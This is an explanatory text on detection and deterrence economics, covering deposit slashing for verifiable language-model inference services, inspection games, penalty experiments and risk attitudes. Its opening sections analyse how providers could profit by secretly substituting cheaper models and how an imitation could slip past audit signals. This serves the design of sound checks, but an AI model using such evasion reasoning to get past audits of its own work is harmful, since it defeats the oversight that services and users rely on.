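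In the message-authentication game, the penalty stays the same until the attacker is caught. A checker that relies on deposits may not have this advantage. In a preprint from August 2026, Shang and colleagues study language-model providers that answer many queries under one deposit. Each time a service catches a provider cheating, the service takes only a share of the remaining deposit, and the provider keeps working.

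Let D be the deposit and s the share that the service takes. An audit always exposes cheating, so p is the audit rate. Services of this kind usually rely on the kept-gain condition for a single query. With a penalty of sD, this one-round test requires

psD ≥ G.

Suppose the deposit is 100, the service takes half of it after each detection, the audit rate is 0.2 and the saving is 10. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so the provider passes the test and cheating breaks even. The next table shows what happens to a provider that cheats anyway.

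| Earlier detections | Remaining deposit | Expected penalty for cheating again | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

Each detection costs the provider money but makes all its later cheating cheaper. A provider that expects to answer many queries therefore has a reason to start cheating, even though it would have none if it considered only the next query.

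To find a deposit that is large enough, one has to add up all the rounds. If the provider cheats every time, it loses a fraction ps of its deposit per round on average, so its average deposit after t rounds is D(1 − ps)ᵗ. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the weight that the provider gives to a payoff one round later. In the preprint it mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be working for the service. The savings from cheating in every round are worth

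G + δG + δ²G + … = G/(1 − δ),

and the expected penalties add up to

psD/(1 − δ(1 − ps)).

Cheating in every round does not pay if the penalties are at least as large as the savings. Rearranging that condition gives

psD ≥ G × (1 + δps/(1 − δ)).

The expression in brackets is the correction factor for the one-round test. Shang and colleagues' example has an audit rate of 1 per cent and confiscation of 20 per cent. With δ = 0.95, the factor is 1 + 0.95 × 0.002/0.05 = 1.038, so the deposit must be 519 times the saving instead of 500.

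The reason for the correction is easier to see after dividing both sides by ps:

D ≥ G/(ps) + Gδ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the deposit that passes the one-round test. The second is the present value of the savings from all later rounds. In the example, the provider expects the equivalent of 19 later rounds after discounting, so the deposit has to grow by 19 times the saving from one round. The provider in the table would need a deposit of 100 + 190 = 290.

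A correction of 3.8 per cent is too small to worry most checkers, but its size depends heavily on the length of a round. Shang and colleagues treat one day as a round, although they estimate that a provider may answer between 10,000 and a million queries before it leaves. If every query counts as a round and the provider expects to answer 10,000 more, the deposit must be 500 + 10,000 = 10,500 times the saving on one query, which is 21 times what the one-round test requires.

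Their value for δ, between 0.92 and 0.98, is also doubtful. They say it follows from a daily chance of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent that a provider leaves and a much smaller cost of tying up money, but those figures give a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. The correction factor in their example would then be between 1.13 and 1.39, even with one round per day.

### Estimates for existing services

Shang and colleagues apply their formula to three services of this kind. At δ = 0.95, they estimate that cheating in every round would raise a provider's payoff by 5.4 to 8.2 per cent at EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 per cent at VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 per cent at Sertn AVS. These figures come from a preprint's calibration rather than from observed cheating, and there are several reasons to treat them with caution.

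The inputs are uncertain. Shang and colleagues say they took EigenAI's audit rate and confiscated share from the EigenAI paper, but Alves and colleagues, who wrote that paper, give no number for either and leave both to a governance process.

The arithmetic also seems wrong in at least one case. For Sertn AVS, the preprint lists an audit rate of 0.5 per cent, confiscation of 10 per cent and a saving of 15 to 25 per cent of the fee. With these values, its formula gives an increase of about 0.14 to 0.24 per cent, a tenth of the published estimate.

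The formula's most serious problem is that it assumes a deposit that only just passes the one-round test. Shang and colleagues put actual deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the query fee. Even at the bottom of this range, the expected penalty at Sertn AVS would be half a fee, at least twice the saving. The correction for repeated reporting, with one round per day and δ = 0.95, adds only about 1 per cent to the one-round requirement. A provider that cheated in every round would therefore lose money on the preprint's figures.

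The gap could still exist for a busy provider. If each query is a round, the saving is a quarter of the fee, and the provider expects to answer 10,000 more queries, then the deposit at Sertn AVS must be about 12,000 times the saving. A deposit of 1,000 fees is only 4,000 times the saving. To find out whether it has this problem, a service should first check its records for how many queries its providers answer under one deposit.

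### Why full confiscation closes the gap

If the service takes the whole deposit at the first detection and the provider then has to leave, the one-round test is sufficient again. Let h be the provider's profit from honest work in one round. Honest work forever is worth h/(1 − δ). A provider that cheats until the service catches it expects

(h + G − pD)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

When the deposit just meets the one-round test, pD equals G, and the expression simplifies to h/(1 − δ(1 − p)). This is less than the value of honest work, because a cheating provider also risks losing its future business. With an audit rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.95, honest work is worth 20 rounds of profit and cheating is worth 16.8.

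Confiscating the whole deposit would not be enough without the exclusion, because a provider that carried on working would have no deposit left to lose and could cheat freely. The service could equally well take part of the deposit and require the provider to replace the missing money before the provider answers another query. Each detection would then cost the provider sD, however often it happened, and a provider that refused to pay would lose its future business.

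The same rule would help with honest providers. If the service wrongly penalises a provider, cutting its deposit from 519 to 415 times the saving, the provider gains a reason to cheat that it didn't have before.

Excluding providers only when their deposits fall below some minimum is a weaker remedy. Suppose the service deducts 20 per cent of the remaining deposit after each detection and excludes a provider once less than a tenth of the original deposit is left. Exclusion then takes 11 detections, or about 1,100 rounds at an audit rate of 1 per cent. Shang and colleagues conclude that such a rule makes almost no difference. They are right if there is one round per day, because 1,100 days is far longer than they expect a provider to stay.

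If each query is a round, however, the provider could reach the minimum within days. A provider with a deposit of 500G that expected to answer 10,000 more queries would save about 1,100G by cheating, but it would lose about 460G of its deposit and the chance to answer almost 9,000 of those queries. Cheating would pay only if honest work earned it less than about 7 per cent of G per query. Treating queries as rounds therefore makes the gap larger, but it also makes exclusion much more effective.

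Shang and colleagues found in simulations that confiscating the whole deposit left providers that cheated strategically 84 to 87 per cent worse off than honest ones. They do not recommend this penalty, because a single false alarm would take an honest provider's whole deposit. The size of that risk depends on how exact the test is. Alves and colleagues repeated language-model queries 10,000 times on the same type of processor and got identical results every time. If those runs were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. With an audit rate of 1 per cent and a deposit of 5,000 fees, errors at that rate would cost an honest provider 1.5 per cent of its fees. Some providers might accept that loss, but a service with a less exact test could not expect them to accept full confiscation.

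Shang and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps partial confiscation and makes the checks depend on the provider's record. Suspicious outputs raise the audit rate, a bad record raises the share confiscated, and the deposit can still be confiscated for some time after a provider asks to withdraw it. In a simulation with deliberately weak initial penalties, these rules reduced the gain from 13.6 to 6.2 per cent for a provider cheating at the most profitable steady rate. The gain disappeared when the initial share confiscated was 30 per cent.

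The scheme depends on cheap signals that reveal a substitute model. Shang and colleagues tested these signals on nine pairs of open models and found that the signals responded even to occasional cheating. But the test used 200 templated prompts, and none of the substitutes was designed to imitate the original. If a provider found a cheap and convincing imitation, the audit rate would not rise, leaving the service with little more than its ordinary random checks.

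### Forging to test the checker

An attacker who doesn't know the detection probability can learn about it by forging. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models an agent who can manipulate repeatedly and a monitor who may be good or bad. Only a good monitor can detect manipulation, and neither side knows the monitor's type. Each time a manipulation goes undetected, the agent becomes more confident that the monitor is bad.

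A version with two gas readings shows the effect. Suppose that a good supplier catches half of all forgeries and a bad one catches none, and that the factory thinks its supplier has a 55 per cent chance of being good. A forgery gains the factory 10, which it keeps even if caught. Being caught brings a penalty of 40 and ends the contract. The factory therefore expects a forgery to be caught with probability 0.275, which is above the break-even probability of 0.25. A single forgery has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.275 × 40 = −1.

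If the forgery escapes, the factory lowers its estimate of the chance of a good supplier to 0.275/0.725, or about 38 per cent. The detection probability for a second forgery is then 0.19, and its expected payoff is about 2.4. The factory gets this opportunity 72.5 per cent of the time, so the plan to forge once and continue if nothing happens is worth

−1 + 0.725 × 2.4 ≈ 0.75.

The first forgery loses money on average but is still worth making as a test. Marinovic and Szydlowski prove more generally that, if the monitor maintains her ability, an agent who looks ahead will manipulate at a somewhat higher chance of detection than one who considers only the immediate payoff.

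Their result can reverse if the monitor lets her skills decline. The agent then has a reason to wait, because detection will become less likely without the agent taking any risk. If the decline is fast enough, an agent who looks ahead manipulates less at first than one who does not.

Replacing the monitor regularly reduces manipulation in their model, because what the agent has learned about one monitor is useless against the next. Having several agents under one monitor also makes each of them manipulate less if she can punish them separately, since each would prefer to let the others take the risk of testing her. If she can punish only the group, they manipulate more, because each bears only part of the penalty.

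The model is theoretical, and its monitor is a person, such as an auditor or company director, whose skill is hard to judge from outside. Attackers have less to learn about a controller that verifies a fixed share of authentication tags, and nothing to learn if they already know that share, as they do in the message-authentication game. A supplier whose checks are strong enough to deter could therefore gain by publishing its checking rate and the results of tests with planted forgeries. If the factory knew the supplier was good, it would expect half of its forgeries to fail, and neither the first nor the second would be worth attempting.

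## When the checker also chooses: inspection games

So far, the gas supplier has chosen a checking rate and kept to it. But if the rate is high enough to keep the factory honest, the checks find nothing, and the supplier could save money by quietly dropping them. The factory would then have a reason to fake again. An *inspection game* models this by letting both the attacker and the checker choose. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to arms control problems in the 1960s and describe later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

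### Two choices instead of one

Suppose a check costs the supplier k and always exposes a false reading in time to prevent any loss. An unchecked false reading costs the supplier D, which can exceed the factory's gain. For example, a false reading might save the factory 10 but cost the supplier D = 20, because the supplier also orders too little gas. With k = 1 and F = 40, the payoffs are as follows.

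| | Supplier checks | Supplier does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Factory fakes | Factory −40, supplier −1 | Factory 10, supplier −20 |
| Factory reports honestly | Factory 0, supplier −1 | Factory 0, supplier 0 |

None of the four combinations lasts, because in each one either the factory or the supplier does better by switching. If the factory fakes, the supplier does better by checking, and if the supplier checks, the factory does better by being honest. When the factory is honest, the supplier saves 1 by not checking. Once the supplier stops checking, the factory can gain 10 by faking.

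A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. This game has only one, and it is *mixed*, meaning that both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. The supplier's checking rate, p, must leave the factory indifferent between faking and not faking, because otherwise the factory would always fake or never fake. This is the break-even condition for a forfeited gain, so p = G/(G+F), or 0.2.

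The factory's faking rate, q, must leave the supplier indifferent as well. A check costs k for certain, and going without one costs qD on average, so

q = k/D,

which is 1/20, or 5 per cent. Nobody has to roll dice for this to happen. The 5 per cent can also describe a large group of factories, one in twenty of which fakes on any given day.

The penalty appears only in the formula for the checking rate. The next table shows how the equilibrium changes if the supplier raises the penalty from 40 to 90.

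| | F = 40 | F = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked | 20% | 10% |
| Readings faked | 5% | 5% |
| Undetected forgeries per 1,000 readings | 40 | 45 |
| Cost of checks, per reading | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss from undetected forgeries, per reading | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Supplier's total cost, per reading | 1 | 1 |

The larger penalty halves the number of checks but does not reduce faking. More forgeries go undetected, and the supplier is no better off.

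### Tsebelis's claim that penalties do not deter

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about drivers and traffic police. A driver deciding whether to speed can't take the chance of meeting the police as given, because the police respond to how much people speed. The chance of rain, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. Tsebelis called treating the two risks alike the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who found a footprint and realised he was no longer dealing only with nature. He accused Becker and other economists of committing it.

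Tsebelis accepted that a higher penalty may reduce offending in the short run. If the gas supplier raises the penalty to 90 and still checks 20 per cent of readings, faking has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the factories stop faking. The supplier then finds no faked readings and checks less often. Once it checks less than 10 per cent of readings, faking has a positive expected payoff again. Tsebelis expected offending to settle back at its original rate.

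The same reasoning applies to rewards for good behaviour. If the supplier gives every factory that reports honestly a discount of 2, the equilibrium checking rate falls to (10 − 2)/50 = 0.16, and the faking rate stays at 5 per cent. Limiting the damage from a forgery can increase faking, because the supplier then has less reason to check. If the supplier reduces D from 20 to 10, the faking rate doubles to 10 per cent.

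Tsebelis argued that the result does not require perfectly rational players, because people would reach the same equilibrium by switching to whichever action had recently worked better for them. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) concluded that the way to reduce crime is to change the payoffs of the police. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reported the same result for a model in which both sides have incomplete information and for another in which they have more than two strategies.

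### What the checker gains from a catch

Tsebelis's result depends on the penalty having no effect on the checker's own payoff. Suppose that the supplier receives a reward R for each forgery it catches. The factory must now fake less often to leave the supplier indifferent:

q = k/(D + R).

With a reward of 20, the faking rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the checking rate stays at 20 per cent. If the supplier keeps the whole penalty, R equals F. The faking rate is then 1/60 (about 1.7 per cent) with a penalty of 40, and 1/110 (about 0.9 per cent) with a penalty of 90. So a larger penalty does reduce faking if the checker collects it, but it also gives the checker a reason to accuse honest senders.

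A reward matters even more when checks come too late to prevent or recover the loss, because D gives the supplier no reason to pay for such checks. The equilibrium faking rate is then k/R. If R is smaller than k, the supplier never checks and the factory always fakes.

Other changes to the model can also overturn the result. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) notes that several economists obtained different results from slight variations, and adds a game with three players. A briber decides whether to offer a bribe, an official whether to return the favour, and an inspector whether to investigate. When all three choose at random in equilibrium, a higher penalty on officials who return the favour reduces completed corruption, but a higher penalty on bribers increases it.

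The second result follows from the official's choice, though it seems odd. The inspection rate must leave the official indifferent, so it doesn't change when the briber's penalty rises. Bribers will then continue only if officials return the favour more often. This makes inspection more rewarding, so bribes must become rarer to keep the inspector indifferent. The increase in returned favours outweighs the fall in bribes. Meter fraud that needs both a factory manager and a corrupt technician could work similarly, and a supplier might do better to raise the technician's penalty than the factory's.

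### Laboratory tests

Experiments can test the equilibrium more directly than crime statistics, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every offence. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) divided 196 people into "inspectees", who could steal money from each other, and "inspectors", who could pay to catch them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design in detail. It also reports 196 subjects, so the two articles probably cover the same experiments and should count as one body of evidence.

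The subjects first earned money in a quiz at the University of Leipzig. They then played 30 rounds in the same role but with changing partners. A theft gained the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it exposed a theft. A caught thief kept the 5 points but paid a penalty, which was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, inspectors should therefore inspect 5/6 of the time under the low penalty and 5/25 of the time under the high one, while the theft rate should be 5/10 under both.

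Half of the subjects played with the low penalty first and half with the high penalty first. The observed figures in the table cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

| | Predicted | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
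| Inspection, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors responded to the higher penalty by inspecting less, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than his theory implies. Theft also fell, which contradicts his claim. Becker's simpler calculation doesn't fit the results well either. Under the high penalty, even at an inspection rate of 31 per cent, theft had an expected loss of about 2.8 points (5 − 0.31 × 25), yet at least a third of inspectees usually stole. Under the low penalty, theft was profitable at every inspection rate in the table, but many people didn't steal.

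Rauhut and Junker tried to explain the pattern with computer simulations. When the simulated players responded exactly to what they had experienced, theft and inspection rose and fell around the equilibrium rates. When random noise made up about half of each decision, the simulations came close to the observed rates. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the deterrent effect. The noise pulls every rate towards 50 per cent, so the simulations were likely to fit data in which most rates were near 50 per cent. Rauhut and Junker also acknowledge that the results depend on the type of noise they chose.

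Rauhut also found that people learn slowly in this game. Each penalty lasted only 15 rounds, so theft might have drifted back towards the predicted rate in a longer experiment. A checker should probably expect a higher penalty to deter at first, then watch whether its staff begin to check less.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for following it. The theory predicted that fines would deter violations but that bonuses would encourage violations. *Bankers, beware*, a Nottingham School of Economics research briefing on the paper's 2011 version, describes how more than 100 volunteers were randomly paired as employers and workers. Workers chose high or low effort, and employers chose whether to inspect. Depending on the version of the game, an inspected worker could receive a bonus for high effort or a fine for low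 effort.

Fines almost halved shirking compared with a version without fines or bonuses. Bonuses slightly increased shirking, because employers inspected less often when an inspection might require them to pay one. Employers and workers together earned almost 19 per cent more with fines than with bonuses, but workers earned less with fines than in the version with neither.

The gas game gives the same prediction about bonuses. If the supplier must pay 1 whenever a check confirms an honest reading, checking costs more, and the equilibrium faking rate rises from 5 per cent to (1 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 9.5 per cent. The game also predicts that fines deter faking if the checker collects them, so the success of fines in this experiment is not necessarily evidence against Tsebelis, whose result concerns penalties that don't change the checker's payoff.

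### The value of a promise

The supplier can avoid the mixed equilibrium if it announces a checking rate and the factory believes it. Avenhaus and colleagues call this *leadership*. Suppose the supplier commits to a rate of 20 per cent, or slightly more to break the factory's tie between honesty and forgery. The factory then reports honestly, and the supplier pays only for the checks, which cost 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per reading. Without commitment, its total cost was 1. The supplier checks equally often either way, so the whole saving comes from the forgeries the factory no longer sends.

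The size of the penalty also matters again. At a penalty of 90, the supplier can commit to checking 10 per cent of readings, which halves its cost to 0.1. Becker's trade-off between checks and penalties therefore works only if people believe the checker's commitment.

Commitment can even justify checks that cost more than the loss they prevent. Suppose a check costs 30 and a forgery costs the supplier 20. Checking any particular reading would lose money, so without commitment the supplier wouldn't check, the factory would always fake, and the supplier would lose 20 per reading. If the supplier instead committed to checking 20 per cent of readings, and this deterred faking, its average cost per reading would fall to 0.2 × 30 = 6.

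A promise to make a fixed number of checks works less well if the attacker can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. The inspector can commit to a random schedule, an idea from Maschler (1966). The attacker then obeys the rules while any visits remain, and can break them safely afterwards.

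Suppose the gas supplier has exactly two checks for ten readings, and the factory wants to fake one reading. The penalty is again four times the gain. By von Stengel's formula, even the best schedule leaves a 36/101 chance (about 36 per cent) that the supplier will have used both checks before the last reading. A factory that waits therefore expects to gain about 3.6. If the supplier gave each reading an independent 20 per cent chance of a check, it would make two checks on average and the factory would only break even. The supplier would need some spare capacity to do this, as in the message-authentication game.

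### Signals that nobody quite believes

The checker also decides how much to trust a signal it has not verified. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies a sender who knows something the receiver does not and sends a message that may be false. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm if the message is false than if it is true, and the receiver then decides what to do.

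The main example is a network defender who installs decoy computers. The defender can make a decoy look busy by running a program that imitates human activity, so that attackers waste time on it, but attackers may detect the program. In this example, the defender sends the false signal and the attacker receives it.

How much the receiver relies on the message depends on what it believed beforehand. In one of their examples, the detector flags 90 per cent of false messages and 30 per cent of true ones. If the receiver already thought one of the two possible facts was very likely, neither the message nor an alarm would change its decision. If its prior belief was between about 19 and 67 per cent, the receiver would like to believe the message unless there is an alarm. But the sender could exploit a receiver who always did so, so in equilibrium both sides choose partly at random.

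The kind of error the detector makes affects how often senders tell the truth. When missed lies and false alarms harm the receiver equally, at least half of the messages in equilibrium are true if the detector has a higher rate of false alarms than of missed lies, and at most half are true if it has a higher rate of missed lies. Pawlick and colleagues also ran numerical experiments, in which the receiver did best when the two rates were equal, so the detector that produces the most honest messages is not always the most useful one.

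These results don't carry over directly to the gas meter. The sender in this model faces no penalty for lying and always wants the receiver to be wrong, whereas a factory that really uses little gas wants the supplier to believe it. But a supplier can also discount the readings it receives, which reduces G.

Suppose half of all factories use little gas, and the other half use more and could save 10 each by sending a low reading. The supplier knows that a share x of low readings are false, so it adds 10x to the bill for every low reading it does not check. A factory that forges successfully then gains only (1 − x) × 10. If a fifth of low readings are false, the gain G falls from 10 to 8, and with a penalty of 40 the break-even detection probability falls from 0.2 to 8/48, or about 0.17.

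The discount does not mean that the supplier can stop all faking with fewer checks. If nobody faked, there would be nothing to discount, and G would return to 10. Below a checking rate of 20 per cent, faking increases until the discount makes it unprofitable to add more. At a rate of 15 per cent, faking breaks even when

0.85 × (1 − x) × 10 = 0.15 × 40,

which gives x ≈ 0.29. About 42 per cent of the high-use factories then fake. Without the discount, each would expect to gain 2.5 by faking, and all of them would do it. Honest low-use factories pay for this improvement, because the supplier overcharges them by an average of 2.5 per reading.

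A discount deters better if it depends on what each sender does. In the gas example, one more forgery hardly changes x, so an individual factory has no reason to hold back. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) considers tests in which the receiver can see how much the person or firm being tested falsifies the results. The receiver marks the results down accordingly, which deters falsification even without a fine. This works only if the test has more than two possible results, because the results must lose value gradually. If nothing else deters falsification, only such a test can provide useful information.

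When whoever relies on a test can't see the falsification, Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend a test standard that is stricter than the real one. Suppose a regulator wants to approve cars that emit at most 100 grams of a pollutant. Approval is worth 10 to the manufacturer, and each gram it hides during the test costs 1. If the test limit is 90, the manufacturer won't disguise a car that emits 101 grams, because hiding 11 grams would cost more than approval is worth. A car that emits 95 grams can still pass, because hiding five grams costs only 5. The regulator approves the right cars even though some manufacturers falsify their results. If falsification were cheaper, the regulator couldn't separate the cars this accurately.

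### Is the announced checking rate credible?

This assumes that the supplier keeps its promise, although it could save money by breaking it. Suppose the factories believe an announced rate of p and report honestly. If the supplier secretly skips its checks for a month, it saves pk per reading. If the factories find out, they stop believing its announcements, and the game returns to the mixed equilibrium, where each reading costs the supplier k instead of pk.

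Let v be the chance that the factories find out and T the number of later months that matter to the supplier. Assuming the same number of readings each month, the promise is worth keeping if

pk ≤ vT(1 − p)k.

The checking cost cancels. At the break-even rate for a forfeited gain, p/(1 − p) equals G/F, so the condition becomes

vT ≥ G/F.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, vT must be at least 0.25. If the supplier expects to send bills for another 12 months, a 2.1 per cent chance of discovery a month is enough to keep it honest. But a supplier about to sell the business has little reason to stay honest.

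A larger penalty makes the promise easier to keep, because the supplier has fewer checks to skip, but harder for others to verify. If the supplier announces a rate of 20 per cent, a factory that goes 14 readings without a check can be suspicious, because this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if the supplier were keeping its promise. At an announced rate of 1 per cent, the factory would need to see 299 readings without a check. It is also difficult to spot a supplier that skips only some of the promised checks. Out of 100 readings, a supplier that checks 20 per cent will make fewer than 15 checks about 8 per cent of the time, and one that has halved its rate will do so about 93 per cent of the time. Factories that compare their records can reach a conclusion sooner.

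The budget provides a quicker test. Checking 20 per cent of 1,000 readings costs 200. If the supplier has set aside only 50, it can check at most 5 per cent, whatever it announces, and a factory that knows this expects to gain 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 from each forgery. If the controller selects readings at random and checks them automatically, the supplier would have to reprogram it to break the promise. But a manager who has to approve every check and is responsible for the budget will be tempted each day to skip checks. A supplier in that position should plan for the 5 per cent faking rate of the game without commitment.

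## How people and firms respond to detection and penalties

Even if everyone believes the checking rate, it will deter attackers only if they weigh gains against losses roughly as the model assumes. The model has so far assumed that they care only about the average payoff. Real attackers may dislike or enjoy risk, exaggerate small probabilities, or misjudge the checking rate, and each of these moves the threshold.

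### Attitudes to risk

Economists describe an attitude to risk by the shape of the utility function. Suppose that an attacker has wealth W and forfeits the gain when caught. The attacker ends with W + G after a successful forgery, W − F after a detected one and W after an honest report. Faking breaks even when

p\* = [U(W + G) − U(W)] / [U(W + G) − U(W − F)].

Let the factory have a wealth of 50, with G = 10 and F = 40 as before. If its utility is the square root of its wealth, each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, which makes the factory risk-averse. The threshold is then

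(√60 − √50)/(√60 − √10) = 0.675/4.584 ≈ 0.15.

If the factory's utility is the square of its wealth, each extra unit of wealth is worth more than the last, so the factory is risk-seeking. The threshold becomes (3,600 − 2,500)/(3,600 − 100), or about 0.31. The table also gives the thresholds for when the factory keeps the gain even if caught, and for a penalty of 50, which would take everything the factory owns.

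| Utility | Forfeited gain, F = 40 | Forfeited gain, F = 50 | Kept gain, F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of wealth (risk-averse) | 0.147 | 0.087 | 0.206 |
| Wealth (risk-neutral) | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Square of wealth (risk-seeking) | 0.314 | 0.306 | 0.344 |

Raising the penalty from 40 to 50 lowers the risk-averse factory's threshold by two-fifths but barely changes the risk-seeking factory's. At a detection probability of 0.2, a penalty of about 31 is enough to keep the risk-averse factory honest, while the risk-seeking factory forges even if it could lose its entire wealth. The risk-seeking factory also forges at a detection probability of 0.25, although doing so loses it 2.5 on average.

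These differences shrink when the sums are small compared with the attacker's wealth. If the factory has 500 instead of 50, the thresholds for a penalty of 40 are 0.196 with square-root utility and 0.208 with squared utility. A large company deciding about one gas bill is therefore close to risk-neutral, unless the decision is made by a manager who could lose their job over it. A checker who does not know the attacker's attitude to risk should not count on risk aversion to make up for missing checks.

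### What Becker inferred about offenders

Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to think certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and he quoted a British judge who thought certainty of detection "far more important". In statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States, the number of offences also usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment. Becker concluded that offenders, on balance, like risk.

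The inference follows from his payoff formula, in which offenders keep the proceeds Y and pay f if convicted. A 1 per cent increase in p lowers expected utility by 1 per cent of

p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)],

and a 1 per cent increase in f lowers it by about 1 per cent of

p × f × U′(Y − f),

where U′ is the utility of one more unit of money. Probability therefore matters more if the average loss of utility per unit of fine, [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]/f, is greater than the loss from the last unit. That requires money to be worth more to the offender at higher levels of wealth, which is the definition of a taste for risk.

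Becker also concluded that an offender who enjoys risk and is only just willing to commit a crime earns less from it, on average, than from safer legal work. People who enjoy risk will accept a lower average income in return for it. The risk-seeking factory that forges at an average loss of 2.5 is an example.

### The objection from lost gains

In 1973, William Brown and Morgan Reynolds challenged the inference that a stronger response to certainty implies a taste for risk. Eide (1997) explains in the survey *Economics of Criminal Behavior* that they measured payoffs from the offender's present wealth, W. An offender who escapes keeps the gain, G, and has W + G. One who is caught loses the gain, bears the penalty, F, and has W − F. With these payoffs, the inference no longer holds.

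The example of the factory with square-root utility shows why. Starting from a detection probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 40, we can raise either the probability to 0.22 or the penalty to 44. We measure the effect by the change in the guaranteed wealth that the factory would value as much as the gamble of forging.

| Factory's wealth | Fall in that level when p rises from 0.2 to 0.22 | Fall when F rises from 40 to 44 |
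|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| 500 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

The factory is risk-averse in both rows, but at a wealth of 500 it responds more to a higher chance of detection than to a higher penalty. More detection means it loses its gains more often as well as paying more penalties, whereas a higher penalty doesn't affect the gains. At a wealth of 50, its aversion to losing nearly everything outweighs this effect.

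Klick and Mungan prove that some risk-averse offenders will respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity whenever detection makes them lose any part of the gain. The prospect of being stopped before completing the offence can have the same effect, but only if the measures that raise the chance of punishment also make the offence less likely to succeed. Extra patrol officers do both, while extra detectives mainly raise the chance of punishment afterwards, so Klick and Mungan suggest comparing the effects of hiring each. They also expect extra policing to reduce thefts of goods more than thefts of cash, because a thief needs time to sell goods and may lose them before then. When they wrote, no evidence could distinguish their explanation from Becker's.

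A later article, Mungan and Klick's *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences* (2016), adds several explanations that likewise need no taste for risk. One is stigma. Suppose a risk-neutral firm caught forging a signal keeps its gain but pays a fine of 15 and suffers a loss of reputation worth 25. At a detection probability of 0.2, its expected loss is 8. Raising the probability by 10% increases that loss to 8.8, but raising the fine by 10% increases it only to 8.3, because the reputational loss stays the same.

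Impatience is another explanation. For someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, doubling a ten-year prison sentence increases its discounted weight by only about 39 per cent. Offenders who cannot pay a higher fine also have little reason to respond to one. Becker's inference is therefore unreliable for most kinds of punishment, and particularly for forgeries, where detection so often cancels the gain.

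### Distorted probabilities

Experiments have repeatedly contradicted the assumption, shared by Becker and his critics, that people multiply each outcome by its probability. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, examine the economics of punishment under two theories that fit the experiments better.

In the first, *rank-dependent utility*, a person ranks the outcomes and replaces their probabilities with decision weights. The weight on the better of two outcomes is w(1 − p), and the worse one receives the rest, 1 − w(1 − p). A common choice for w is a formula by the psychologist Drazen Prelec:

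w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

with α between 0 and 1. It exaggerates small probabilities and plays down large ones. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 1, the values that Dhami and al-Nowaihi use to draw the curve. It assumes that the factory knows the detection probability, forfeits its gain when caught and has no other aversion to risk.

| Detection probability | Weight on being caught | Actual expected payoff | Payoff as the factory weighs it |
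|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.376 | 0 | −8.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | −15 | −18.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.781 | −35 | −29.0 |

The factory stops forging at a detection probability of just under 0.05 instead of 0.2, which is a strong distortion. With α = 0.65, the threshold would be about 0.09.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi ask whether Becker's case for rare checks and severe penalties survives. They prove that it does: however small the detection probability, a large enough penalty deters. If the factory keeps its gain when caught, the smallest sufficient penalty becomes

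F = G/[1 − w(1 − p)].

At a detection probability of 0.01, this is about 105 instead of 1,000. People who exaggerate small chances are easier to deter with rare checks, which strengthens Becker's case.

Probability weighting does not explain why certainty should deter more than severity. Raising the detection probability by 10 per cent, from 0.2 to 0.22, raises the weight on being caught by only 4 per cent, while a 10 per cent increase in the penalty has its full effect. The factory in the table therefore responds more to severity, although it would respond more to certainty if detection were already very likely. Klick and Mungan cite work by William Neilson and Harold Winter in which risk-averse offenders with rank-dependent utility still respond more to certainty. Whether offenders behave this way depends on the shape of the distortion and on how likely detection already is.

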